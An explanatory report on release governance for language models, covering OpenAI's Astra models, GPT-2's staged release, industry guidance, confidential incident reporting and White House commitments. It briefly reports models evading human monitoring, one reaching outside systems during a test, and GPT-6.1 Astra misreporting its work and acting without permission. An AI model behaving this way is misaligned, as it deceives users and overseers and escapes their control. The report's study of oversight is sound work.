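# How AI developers, governments and the public share responsibility for releasing language models

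## What developers, governments and the public each know and can do

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use them to write, answer questions, program and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks on a computer. Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the company that built it, and someone has to judge beforehand whether that is safe enough.

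The developer, the company or group that trains the model, makes that judgement in most cases. Governments write the laws that developers work under, and a few run their own testing centres. Members of the public use the model or live alongside people who do. They often use it through a deployer, a business or public body that builds the model into its own product. Campaign groups, academics, journalists and independent testers, together called civil society, monitor developers and governments from outside. Most arguments about release concern frontier models, the most capable of their time, because nobody has experience with what they can do.

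### From training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, went through the usual steps partly in public view. Engineers first train a model on text until it predicts text well. Then, in a stage called reinforcement learning, they set it tasks and reward successful attempts, which is largely how a model learns to work as an agent that does long jobs with little supervision. Only the developer sees what happens at this stage, unless it chooses to share it. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused parts of its work on Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over its hacking ability. The same month, OpenAI halted its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal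 test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The developer's staff then measure what the model can do and try to get past its safeguards, the refusal training and filters that stop it from giving dangerous help or taking harmful actions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of some dangerous ability may not be released until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk, and one that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. Staff also use a new model in their daily work before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this internal use as a separate stage with its own tests and close monitoring.

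People outside the company may then test the model before its release (pre-deployment testing). A diagram in OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists a network of red-teamers (experts who attack a model to find its weaknesses), academic partners, and two government bodies: the US testing centre CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

The developer decides internally whether to release a model. At OpenAI, staff write one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads both, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to go ahead. Top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, so the details may change. Axios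 reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the company slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after finding that the model's hacking ability could reach the Critical level.

On release day the developer publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Outsiders rely on it heavily, but it can contain errors that they can't detect by reading it. For example, nineteen days after Astra's launch, OpenAI (2026) corrected the card's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set the test up incorrectly.

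Monitoring continues for as long as people use the model. In its answers to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme through which AI companies describe their safety practices, OpenAI listed automatic classifiers, rules and human review among its ways of detecting misuse. Deployers see what happens to their own customers, which the developer may miss. It is less clear how well monitoring works on agents. FBC News' *OpenAI unveils Astra AI model with improved speed, new concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI cautioned when it launched Astra that the model sometimes tries to evade human monitoring.

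### Ways of releasing a model

A developer can give only selected users access to a model. Astra went first to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems before others had access, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). If the developer then gives more users access as evidence of safety comes in, the practice is called staged release.

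A developer can also let anyone use the model while keeping it on its own servers. Users reach it through a website or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. One reason OpenAI has given for this approach is that it helps the company enforce its rules. The company sees the requests and can block a user, tighten a filter or withdraw the model.

A developer can also publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and make up the model. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, study it without asking permission, retrain it, and remove its safeguards.

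A developer can withdraw a model after the first two kinds of release, but not after the third. If it finds a fault in a model on its own servers, it can switch the model off the same day, though it cannot undo what people have already done with the answers. Once outsiders have copies of the weights, no company or court can recall them all. The same is true if someone steals the weights from a company's servers, whatever kind of release the company chose. Staging helps less with the third kind of release because no stage can be reversed, although OpenAI tried it in 2019 when it published GPT-2 in successively larger sizes.

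### What each party has and lacks

The developer has the model, all the test results (including unfavorable ones) and the record of how people use the product. It also earns money from release and loses money by waiting. It knows less about the model than outsiders tend to assume. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that neural networks, the type of program behind language models, are hard to interpret, and that nobody can try every possible input. An overconfident company may therefore release something harmful in good faith.

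Governments, unlike companies, can compel disclosure, levy fines and take a product off the market. Some of these powers already apply to model releases. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Intelligence agencies also hold classified knowledge about hostile hackers and weapons programmes. A developer can measure whether its model helps with a certain kind of attack without knowing that somebody is preparing one.

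Governments depend on companies for access to models and often for the expertise to interpret what they find. Askell and colleagues observed that regulators who cannot tell how risky a system is may be far too strict or far too lenient. A company that dislikes one country's rules can also often move to another. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release, which suggests that OpenAI does not think these bodies are strong enough yet.

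Members of the public learn about harms by experiencing them. A patient who followed bad medical advice or a firm whose network an agent broke into has information that no test before release will produce. Most of civil society also has no financial stake in the launch. But a member of the public typically sees little beyond the finished product and the system card. Askell and colleagues compared the buyer of an AI system to an airline passenger, who cannot inspect the flight software and so cannot refuse to pay for a bad version of it. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor plan if a failure might be catastrophic. Many of the people at risk are also not customers. When a court buys a biased program to decide who stays in jail before trial, the program harms the accused, who had no say in the purchase.

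### How competition can reduce spending on safety

Many people who work at AI developers plainly want to be careful, but Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, explained why good intentions may not be enough. Testing takes time. If the first company to market gets the largest reward, a company that cuts its testing overtakes its rivals, who then have a reason to cut theirs. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as before, with more dangerous products. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself, given what it expects of the others, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

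Suppose companies A and B are finishing similar models, and each can either spend three more months on safety tests or release its model now. The figures are invented and represent profit in hundreds of millions of dollars, after losses from lawsuits and damage to reputation.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 6, B 6 | A 1, B 8 |
| **A rushes** | A 8, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |

Suppose A thinks B will test with probability *p*. A's expected payoff is 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 5*p* if it tests, and 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 5*p* if it rushes. Rushing is better by 2 whatever A believes about B. B reasons the same way, so both rush and earn 3, though both would earn 6 if both tested. Trust doesn't solve this, because even a company certain that its rival will test does better by rushing.

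Suppose the two companies share their accident records and learn that customers leave a rushed model when a tested one is available. The reward for rushing alone falls from 8 to 5. A's expected payoff from rushing becomes 3 + 2*p*, so testing is the better choice whenever *p*, the probability that B tests, is above two thirds. If A thinks B is only 50 percent likely to test, it still rushes (4 from rushing against 3.5 from testing). But if an external auditor, an outside body that checks a company's safety controls, inspects both companies and A's estimate rises to 90 percent, A tests (5.5 from testing against 4.8 from rushing). Information about the danger made cooperation possible, but A also needed information about B's conduct before it would test.

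An enforced rule works even without trust. If a regulator fines any company in the original table 3 for skipping the tests, a company that rushes gets 5*p* and one that tests still gets 1 + 5*p*, so both companies test. This assumes that the regulator catches every offender. If it catches only half of them, the expected fine is 1.5, less than the 2 that a company gains by rushing, so both companies still rush. With these numbers, the regulator has to catch more than two in three offenders, which it can hardly do without access to the companies' tests.

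Companies also face the same choice again with the next model, and Askell and colleagues argue that repetition generally makes cooperation easier. Suppose each company tests until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later round. A company that rushes first earns 8 in that round and 3 in each round after it, whereas it would have earned 6 every round if both had kept testing. With the payoffs in the original table, testing is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is above 40 percent. This, too, requires that each company can see what the other did.

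The table leaves out the effects on the public. If each rushed release did 4 worth of damage to other people, two of them would do 8 worth of damage while earning the companies 6, and neither company would have any reason to count that damage. Cooperation between companies isn't always good for the public either. A price war is a collective action problem for sellers but benefits their customers, which is why antitrust law forbids competitors to end one by agreement. In *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, OpenAI still defends competition between AI companies in general, arguing that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

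Askell and colleagues called their argument an analysis of pessimistic scenarios. It applies only where being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and in many markets latecomers do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. The table also treats testing as a yes-or-no choice, but real companies test more or less thoroughly, and a company may fall short by accident or without its rivals being able to tell. Drug companies also gain from speed, yet there is no general race to the bottom on drug safety. According to the paper, this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

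Its comparison of two industry schemes is consistent with the calculation about fines. Observers generally rate the US nuclear operators' inspection body above the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator backs the nuclear scheme and can impose penalties. The two industries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the matter.

By 2026 developers faced this problem in practice. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised with staff the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, and that agreement looked hard to reach. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models anyway. A company facing the payoffs in the original table would not have done that. Either the summer's incidents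 had changed the payoffs, or the company had motives other than profit, which Askell and colleagues had always thought likely.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI went further and dropped the release of a nearly finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). The model could do more than earlier ones without human help, and it wrote better. It was due to appear in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's programming tool.

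Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. Accounts differed on how final the decision was. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story (Beaumont, 2026), called it a delay, while the Journal wrote that OpenAI would instead work on making later models safer.

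OpenAI made the decision itself. Its researchers found the faults, its managers weighed them, and the public learned of the decision from a newspaper. Outsiders could confirm that October's model did not come out. They could also study its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which was on sale and had a system card, but they could not check Jain's comparison of the two without access to the unreleased model. OpenAI has promised to publish its safety findings with each frontier model release, but that promise does not cover a model it never releases. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but did not define the bar in the statement that the Associated Press carried. The bar evidently allowed some bad behaviour, since GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale with a known tendency to evade monitoring.

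Outsiders also could not check OpenAI's motive. Siddiqui reported that the company was short of computing capacity that month and had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump in Washington. Either fact could give a sceptic reason to doubt the stated motive. However, OpenAI gave up a more capable product weeks before its launch and described the faults unflatteringly, which is a lot to give up for show. The test results, which OpenAI held, would help to settle whether the stated motive was the real one.

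## Proposals for dividing responsibility, 2019 to 2024

### The staged release of GPT-2

Seven years before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI held back a much weaker model, GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion weights and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam and abuse in bulk. In February 2019, it released a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

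OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2, but it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. It also asked governments to track how AI spreads through society and measure what new systems can do, so that developers and officials would have better evidence for publication decisions.

In May, OpenAI announced a staged release, with time to study each version before the next. It had released a version with 124 million weights in February, and followed it with one of 355 million in May, one of 774 million in August and the full model in November. Four outside partners worked with the full model before its public release. OpenAI said in August that Cornell University was studying whether readers believe machine-written news, and that the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how extremists might use the model.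 It said the University of Oregon was examining the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin was examining whether software can detect output from retrained versions of the model. OpenAI also published a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing models, so that other organisations could set up similar partnerships.

Cornell's results influenced the last stage of the release. Readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI wrote in November that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. The Middlebury team's results were less reassuring, because the team had retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

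OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output, but judged it not accurate enough to use alone. If one in a hundred posts on a website were machine-written, and the detector were right about 95 percent of posts of either kind, then in a million posts it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written ones but also flag 49,500 that people wrote. About five in six of its flags would be wrong.

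By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The delay may have helped, GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or people may have misused it without being noticed. A single release, with nothing to compare it to, is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

The release is more informative about how other developers behave. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had published a full-size version. A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also held back the large versions of its own model. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Conor Leahy announced that he would publish his replica in defiance of OpenAI's plan, but changed his mind after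 talking with the company and other researchers. No rule required this restraint, and it lasted for months, but other developers released larger models between August and November. OpenAI still completed its staged release, to give later developers a test case.

### The case against withholding

People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the experiment, according to CSET, even though GPT-2 was not especially risky. But Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, said that academic language researchers reacted largely negatively. Many saw nothing special in the model and suspected that OpenAI wanted headlines.

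The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out that OpenAI had given the full model to a few journalists but not to researchers, and had published a list of risks without a rigorous assessment. EFF also objected to the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. There, a researcher who finds a flaw waits until the vendor has fixed it before publishing. No vendor could fix the danger of convincing fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF doubted that any one organisation could judge its own work objectively, and wanted a wider group of experts to take part in decisions about release.

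Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that secrecy was the wrong defence against this kind of danger. He thought that society can only protect itself from destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, by restricting access, but that deceptive ones, such as Photoshop, lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding the model hurt the students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups from copying it.

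The Gradient, which had published Zhang's article, also ran a reply defending the company, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. It argued that the comparison with Photoshop fails because fake media has never been so easy to make, and people have never relied so much on social media for the truth. Zhang limited his own argument, since he thought that nobody should make sufficiently destructive technologies easily accessible. By 2026 some models had come closer to being that destructive. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* notes that when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, it could point to thousands of vulnerabilities that the model had found in operating systems and browsers. OpenAI had no comparable evidence in 2019.

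OpenAI partly answered the complaint about access by working with the four partners, but it chose them itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access for publishing unflattering results.

The dispute over GPT-2 continued in 2025, when Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting this history in its post *How we think about safety and alignment*. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post biased OpenAI towards releasing a model unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In 2019 the company had withheld GPT-2 on much weaker evidence.

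### The joint principles of 2022

In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all offered language models through APIs, published three principles as shared advice in *Best practices for deploying language models*.

"Prohibit misuse" means a developer publishes rules against harmful uses, such as spam and fraud, and enforces them. The rules should name the areas that need extra scrutiny and ban high-risk uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics. To enforce them, the developer can limit how many requests a user sends, filter content, watch for unusual activity and approve a deployer's product before it goes live.

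Under "Mitigate unintentional harm", the developer should evaluate the model thoroughly, reduce bias in the training data and use human feedback to train away unsafe behaviour. It should also document the weaknesses that remain, such as a tendency to write insecure code.

Under "Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders", developers should build teams with varied backgrounds, seek broad outside input and publish what they learn about safety and misuse, and people who review model outputs for a living should have good working conditions and be able to decline a task.

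Nearly all of these duties fall on developers. Civil society gives its views when a company asks for them, and government has no assigned task. The principles also do not specify which test results should stop a release. The three companies acknowledged that they wrote from their own experience with APIs. They hoped the advice would also suit other kinds of release, but much of it cannot work for a model with published weights.

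Anthropic, Google and Microsoft issued statements supporting the advice, but none promised in its statement to follow it. CSET also welcomed the advice. Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, commended the three companies that published it for taking a first step, but wanted more people from academia, industry and civil society to help write the norms. He thought the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

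### The Partnership on AI's guidance

The Partnership on AI is a network of more than 100 companies, universities, media organisations and non-profits. It began working with OpenAI on norms for publishing research in June 2019, after the release of GPT-2. In October 2023 it released *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for public comment. (Foundation models are trained on broad data, and others can build on them.) More than 40 institutions helped draft the guidance. None of the working group's 15 members represented a government. Eight came from companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and the other seven came from research centres, civil society and the Partnership's own staff.

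To use the guidance, a developer picks one of three levels of capability: a specialised model such as a music generator, an advanced or general-purpose model such as a chatbot, or a frontier model. It then picks one of four kinds of release: open weights, access through the developer's own servers or an API, closed development with a few outside testers, or a limited release for research. The combination determines which of 22 guidelines apply. Most guidelines include minimum practices and further ones for developers who want to do more.

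Fairly few guidelines apply to a music generator with open weights. The developer should test the model internally, publish basic information such as its architecture and its approach to training data, and build in safety features that users can't easily remove. All 22 guidelines apply to a frontier model that stays on the developer's servers. Its developer should write down its testing plans before research begins. Before release, it should give outside researchers enough access, computing power and time to evaluate the model, and commission independent experts to attack it. It should also decide in advance what would lead it to retire the model.

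The proposal has no list for frontier models with open weights. It recommends that their developers begin with staged and restricted access, and consider publishing the weights later if safeguards have proved adequate. This works only if the weights stay secret in the meantime. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers before publishing the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which describes the leak, estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes several weeks, months or even years.

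The guidance gives civil society a larger role than the 2022 principles did, since outside researchers test frontier models and independent experts can review the plans. But the developer chooses the testers and decides when a model is too dangerous to release. Government receives plans and records where a law requires it. The Partnership wrote in *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* that it wanted to complement regulation, not replace it, and it welcomed the pledges that companies had made to the White House that summer. Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union, who sat on its steering committee, supported the guidance and called urgently for updated regulation.

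### Confidential reporting between developers, government and experts

These proposals all left governments largely dependent on what companies chose to publish. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers send confidential reports to government and to one another. The ten co-authors came from universities, research centres and one developer, Google DeepMind. One of them, Gillian Hadfield, had worked with Askell and Brundage on the 2019 paper about competition. The 2024 co-authors also expected outside scrutiny to discourage companies from cutting corners.

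The Partnership on AI set up the AI Incident Database, which held more than 2,000 reports by 2024. These reports covered tangible harms from systems already in use, but not near misses or dangers that a developer had found before release.

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report three categories of information. The first, development and deployment, covers current and planned training runs, the data, computing power and methods behind them, and how customers use the finished models. Developers would report this only to government, because much of it is commercially sensitive. The second, risks and harms, covers safety test results from before and after release, incidents and near misses, and evidence of dangerous abilities such as deception or help with weapons. The third, mitigations, covers the developer's safeguards and internal controls, including occasions when those controls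 failed or staff did not use them. Developers would report on risks and mitigations to government, other participating developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society.

It is hard to decide what rival developers should be allowed to see, because a method that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. Kolt and colleagues do not settle whether other developers should learn about such methods. They also leave the timing of reports open. Developers might report a fixed number of days before release, or whenever a model crosses some threshold of ability. The timing matters because a report that arrives after release cannot inform the decision to release.

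A government body that receives reports must be able to protect secrets, understand the reports, act on them and stay impartial. Kolt and colleagues argue that governments need to develop this new combination of abilities, and suggest sending some reports directly to agencies that specialise in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Independent experts, who receive reports and advise officials on what to ask developers for, also need strong information security. A developer receives reports only if it contributes its own, which prevents companies from learning from their rivals' accidents while hiding their own.

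### Trade secrets, reputation and lawsuits

Companies have several reasons to resist such a plan, including the risk to their trade secrets. To protect those secrets, Kolt and colleagues propose telling different recipients different amounts. An incident report to rivals would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's architecture, data and training methods. A developer could also send the details of a dangerous ability to one government agency but not to others.

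Reports to other developers and experts could omit the company's name to protect its reputation, while a government body with good enough security would receive the name. Kolt and colleagues concede that recipients of the anonymous reports may still guess the company. If five developers take part, each one knows that a report it receives from a developer must be from one of the other four, and the style of the tests may narrow it down further.

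Liability is harder to deal with, because a report that a model helped someone break into a hospital's network could become evidence in a lawsuit. A company that must report every test result also has a reason to run fewer tests. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, legal provisions that protect companies from liability arising from their participation in reporting. Environmental and financial regulation already contain such provisions. Only the law can provide this protection, so a purely voluntary scheme could not offer it. Kolt and colleagues also don't say whether an injured person could use a report in court. If reports couldn't be used, companies could report more freely, but victims might find it harder to prove their case.

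Developers may also stay out of a voluntary scheme because they fear that their rivals will. Kolt and colleagues suggest something like a bond, which each developer would pay before joining and get back in instalments as long as it reports in good faith.

Such a bond deters concealment less as the developer gets its money back. In an invented example, a developer deposits $10 million, gets $2.5 million back each year, and loses whatever remains if it is caught hiding an incident. Reporting an incident would cost it $2 million in lost business, and a hidden incident has a 30 percent chance of being discovered. Before the first repayment, hiding the incident would cost the developer $3 million on average (30 percent of $10 million), so it reports. After two repayments, only $5 million remains and the average loss falls to $1.5 million, which is less than the cost of reporting, so it hides the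 incident. A law could let regulators punish misreporting and approve independent auditors to detect it.

### One dangerous test result, reported three ways

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests an unreleased model on a program that many businesses use for remote access to their networks. In 6 of 20 attempts, the model finds a previously unknown flaw and writes code to exploit it. The table shows one way to report the result. The government and industry columns apply Kolt and colleagues' categories and their cybersecurity examples. Under their framework, reports do not go to the general public, so the last column follows the Partnership on AI's advice to publish test results unless publication carries sufficient risk of harm.

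| | Government | Other developers and independent experts | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is reporting** | Developer's name | Name removed | Developer's name, on the system card |
| **Test result** | 6 of 20, with the flaw and the exploit code going only to the cybersecurity agency | 6 of 20 and the test method, without the flaw or the code | The model has strong hacking ability, with no details useful to an attacker |
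| **The model** | Architecture, data, computing power and release plans | Nothing | Basic description |
| **Safeguards** | Full account, including failures | Which ones worked and which failed | General description |

The cybersecurity agency can check whether hostile hackers already know about the flaw. Other developers can run the same test on their own models, and experts can tell officials whether 6 successes in 20 is alarming. The public learns that a danger exists but cannot tell from the system card how serious it is. The company that makes the remote-access program needs the details most urgently, since only it can fix the flaw for everyone. Kolt and colleagues do not list the company as a recipient, so the developer or the agency would have to contact it separately.

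### Duties by party

All four proposals call for developers to assess the harm their models could do and for people outside the company to contribute. They differ most on the role of government. In 2019 OpenAI wanted governments to measure AI's abilities and effects, and Kolt and colleagues wanted officials to receive reports and respond to them. The proposals of 2022 and 2023 gave government no comparable task.

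None of the four proposals assigns the duties in the last four rows of the table. The Partnership on AI told each developer to define for itself when a model should not be released, which leaves no common limit. Kolt and colleagues wanted governments to have legal authority to respond to reports, but did not specify whether that included blocking a release.

| Duty | GPT-2 release, 2019 | Joint principles, 2022 | Partnership on AI, 2023 | Kolt and colleagues, 2024 |
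|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers:** assess possible harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Developers:** publish known weaknesses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, reports are confidential |
| **Developers:** release in stages | Yes | No | For frontier models | No |
| **Developers:** let outsiders test before full release | Yes, chosen partners | No | For frontier models | No |
| **Developers:** share safety lessons with rivals | By publishing them | By publishing them | Recommended | Confidentially, if rivals also report |
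| **Government:** build its own knowledge of models | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Government:** respond to reported dangers | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Civil society:** study models or advise on risks | Yes | Advice only | Yes | Yes, vetted experts |
| **Anyone:** set a common limit on acceptable risk | No | No | No | No |
| **Anyone:** overrule a developer that wants to release | No | No | No | No |
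| **Anyone:** give the public a binding say | No | No | No | No |
| **Anyone:** compensate people whom a model harms | No | No | No | No |

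## Company pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026

While the Partnership on AI was still drafting its guidance, leading developers made their first major safety promises to a government. In July 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges a company to keep. The Trump White House obtained a second set of promises, the Accord on Super Intelligence, in September 2026. The 2023 promises are mostly about how companies treat their models and what they tell others about them, while the 2026 promises are about how companies check themselves.

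### The eight commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the White House pledge in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence. The pledge was three pages long, and the companies intended to follow it until regulation on the same issues took effect.

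Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had done what they promised. The table gives the average score for each commitment.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack new models to look for dangers such as help with weapons, hacking, self-copying and bias | 35% |
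| Information sharing | Work toward telling other companies and governments about dangers | 53% |
| Weight security | Protect unreleased weights from thieves and disloyal staff | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Marking AI content | Make it possible to recognise AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests | 64% |
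| Research on social risks | Study harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people understand it | 35% |

The companies promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about trust and safety risks, dangerous or unexpected abilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. The first promise is very hard to break, since a company that has held one meeting about sharing has arguably worked toward it. It also doesn't specify which government body should hear about a danger or what a report should contain. Kolt and colleagues tried to fill in those details the following year with their plan for confidential reports.

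The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they didn't cover a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. When the second group of companies signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

### What outsiders could confirm

The commitments contained no test of whether a company had kept them, so Wang and colleagues turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions. Three of the questions, for example, covered red-teaming: whether a company's own staff had attacked the model, whether outside experts had, and whether the attacks covered all the listed dangers. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

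The two agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about 50 percent of the time, so the scores involve a fair amount of judgement. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' ambiguous wording.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). The average was 53 percent. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier models.

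Companies that signed in July 2023 had an average score of 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They have no scores from before July 2023, so the difference doesn't show that signing made those companies more careful.

The 92 percent average for marking AI content overstates how well companies did, because half of them made no audio or image models and passed automatically. The other half averaged about 84 percent. Weight security ranks last on either of its two averages, which differ because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. The paper lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, but its score table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average over 16 companies by 6 points.

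A company may have good reasons to say little about how it protects its weights, since the details could help a thief. But at least one company had published enough to pass each of the three questions on the subject, which suggests that the others could say more without much risk. No company passed the question about helping citizens understand the technology's nature, abilities, limits and effects, though few would need to keep that work secret.

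A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

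### Who shared information about dangers

Four of the 30 questions concerned information sharing, and the answers differed widely.

| Question | Companies that passed |
|---|---|
| Has the company joined a forum for sharing information? | 16 of 16 |
| Does it share non-public information with other companies? | 9 of 16 |
| Does its forum pass on information about risks? | 7 of 16 |
| Does it share non-public information with government? | 2 of 16 |

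All 16 companies passed the first question because they had joined a consortium run by CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. Membership alone did not show that anyone in the consortium discussed dangers. Without that question, the companies earned 18 of 48 possible points, which lowers their average from 53 to 37.5 percent.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the question on sharing information about dangers with the government. Both had signed agreements that let CAISI test their models directly. Wang and colleagues did not count other companies' dealings with officials, such as selling them AI systems or testifying to Congress, as sharing this information.

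Meta argued that it had kept the commitment by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers disagreed and counted only information that wasn't public. Governments and rivals can read what a developer publishes, so Meta's reading isn't absurd, but a developer can't safely publish everything a government may need to know, such as a working method for getting past a safeguard. The White House had not made anyone responsible for deciding which reading was right.

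More than two companies may have told governments about dangers. A company that sent confidential warnings would get no point unless it disclosed that it had done so, and it may not be free to disclose what it told an agency. The same problem affects any attempt to judge a confidential scheme from outside. If every developer had joined the scheme that Kolt and colleagues proposed and kept quiet about it, the study would have recorded no sharing. The two agreements with CAISI suggest that a company can partly solve this problem by announcing that it has an arrangement with a government without revealing what it reports.

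Some other evidence suggests that information sharing was weak. In 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming and marking AI content, but less evidence of progress on information sharing. The companies could have described any sharing efforts in their replies.

### Conditional promises in safety frameworks

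Sixteen companies, including some from outside the United States, made further promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Twelve developers then published safety frameworks, which are policies for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is one of them.

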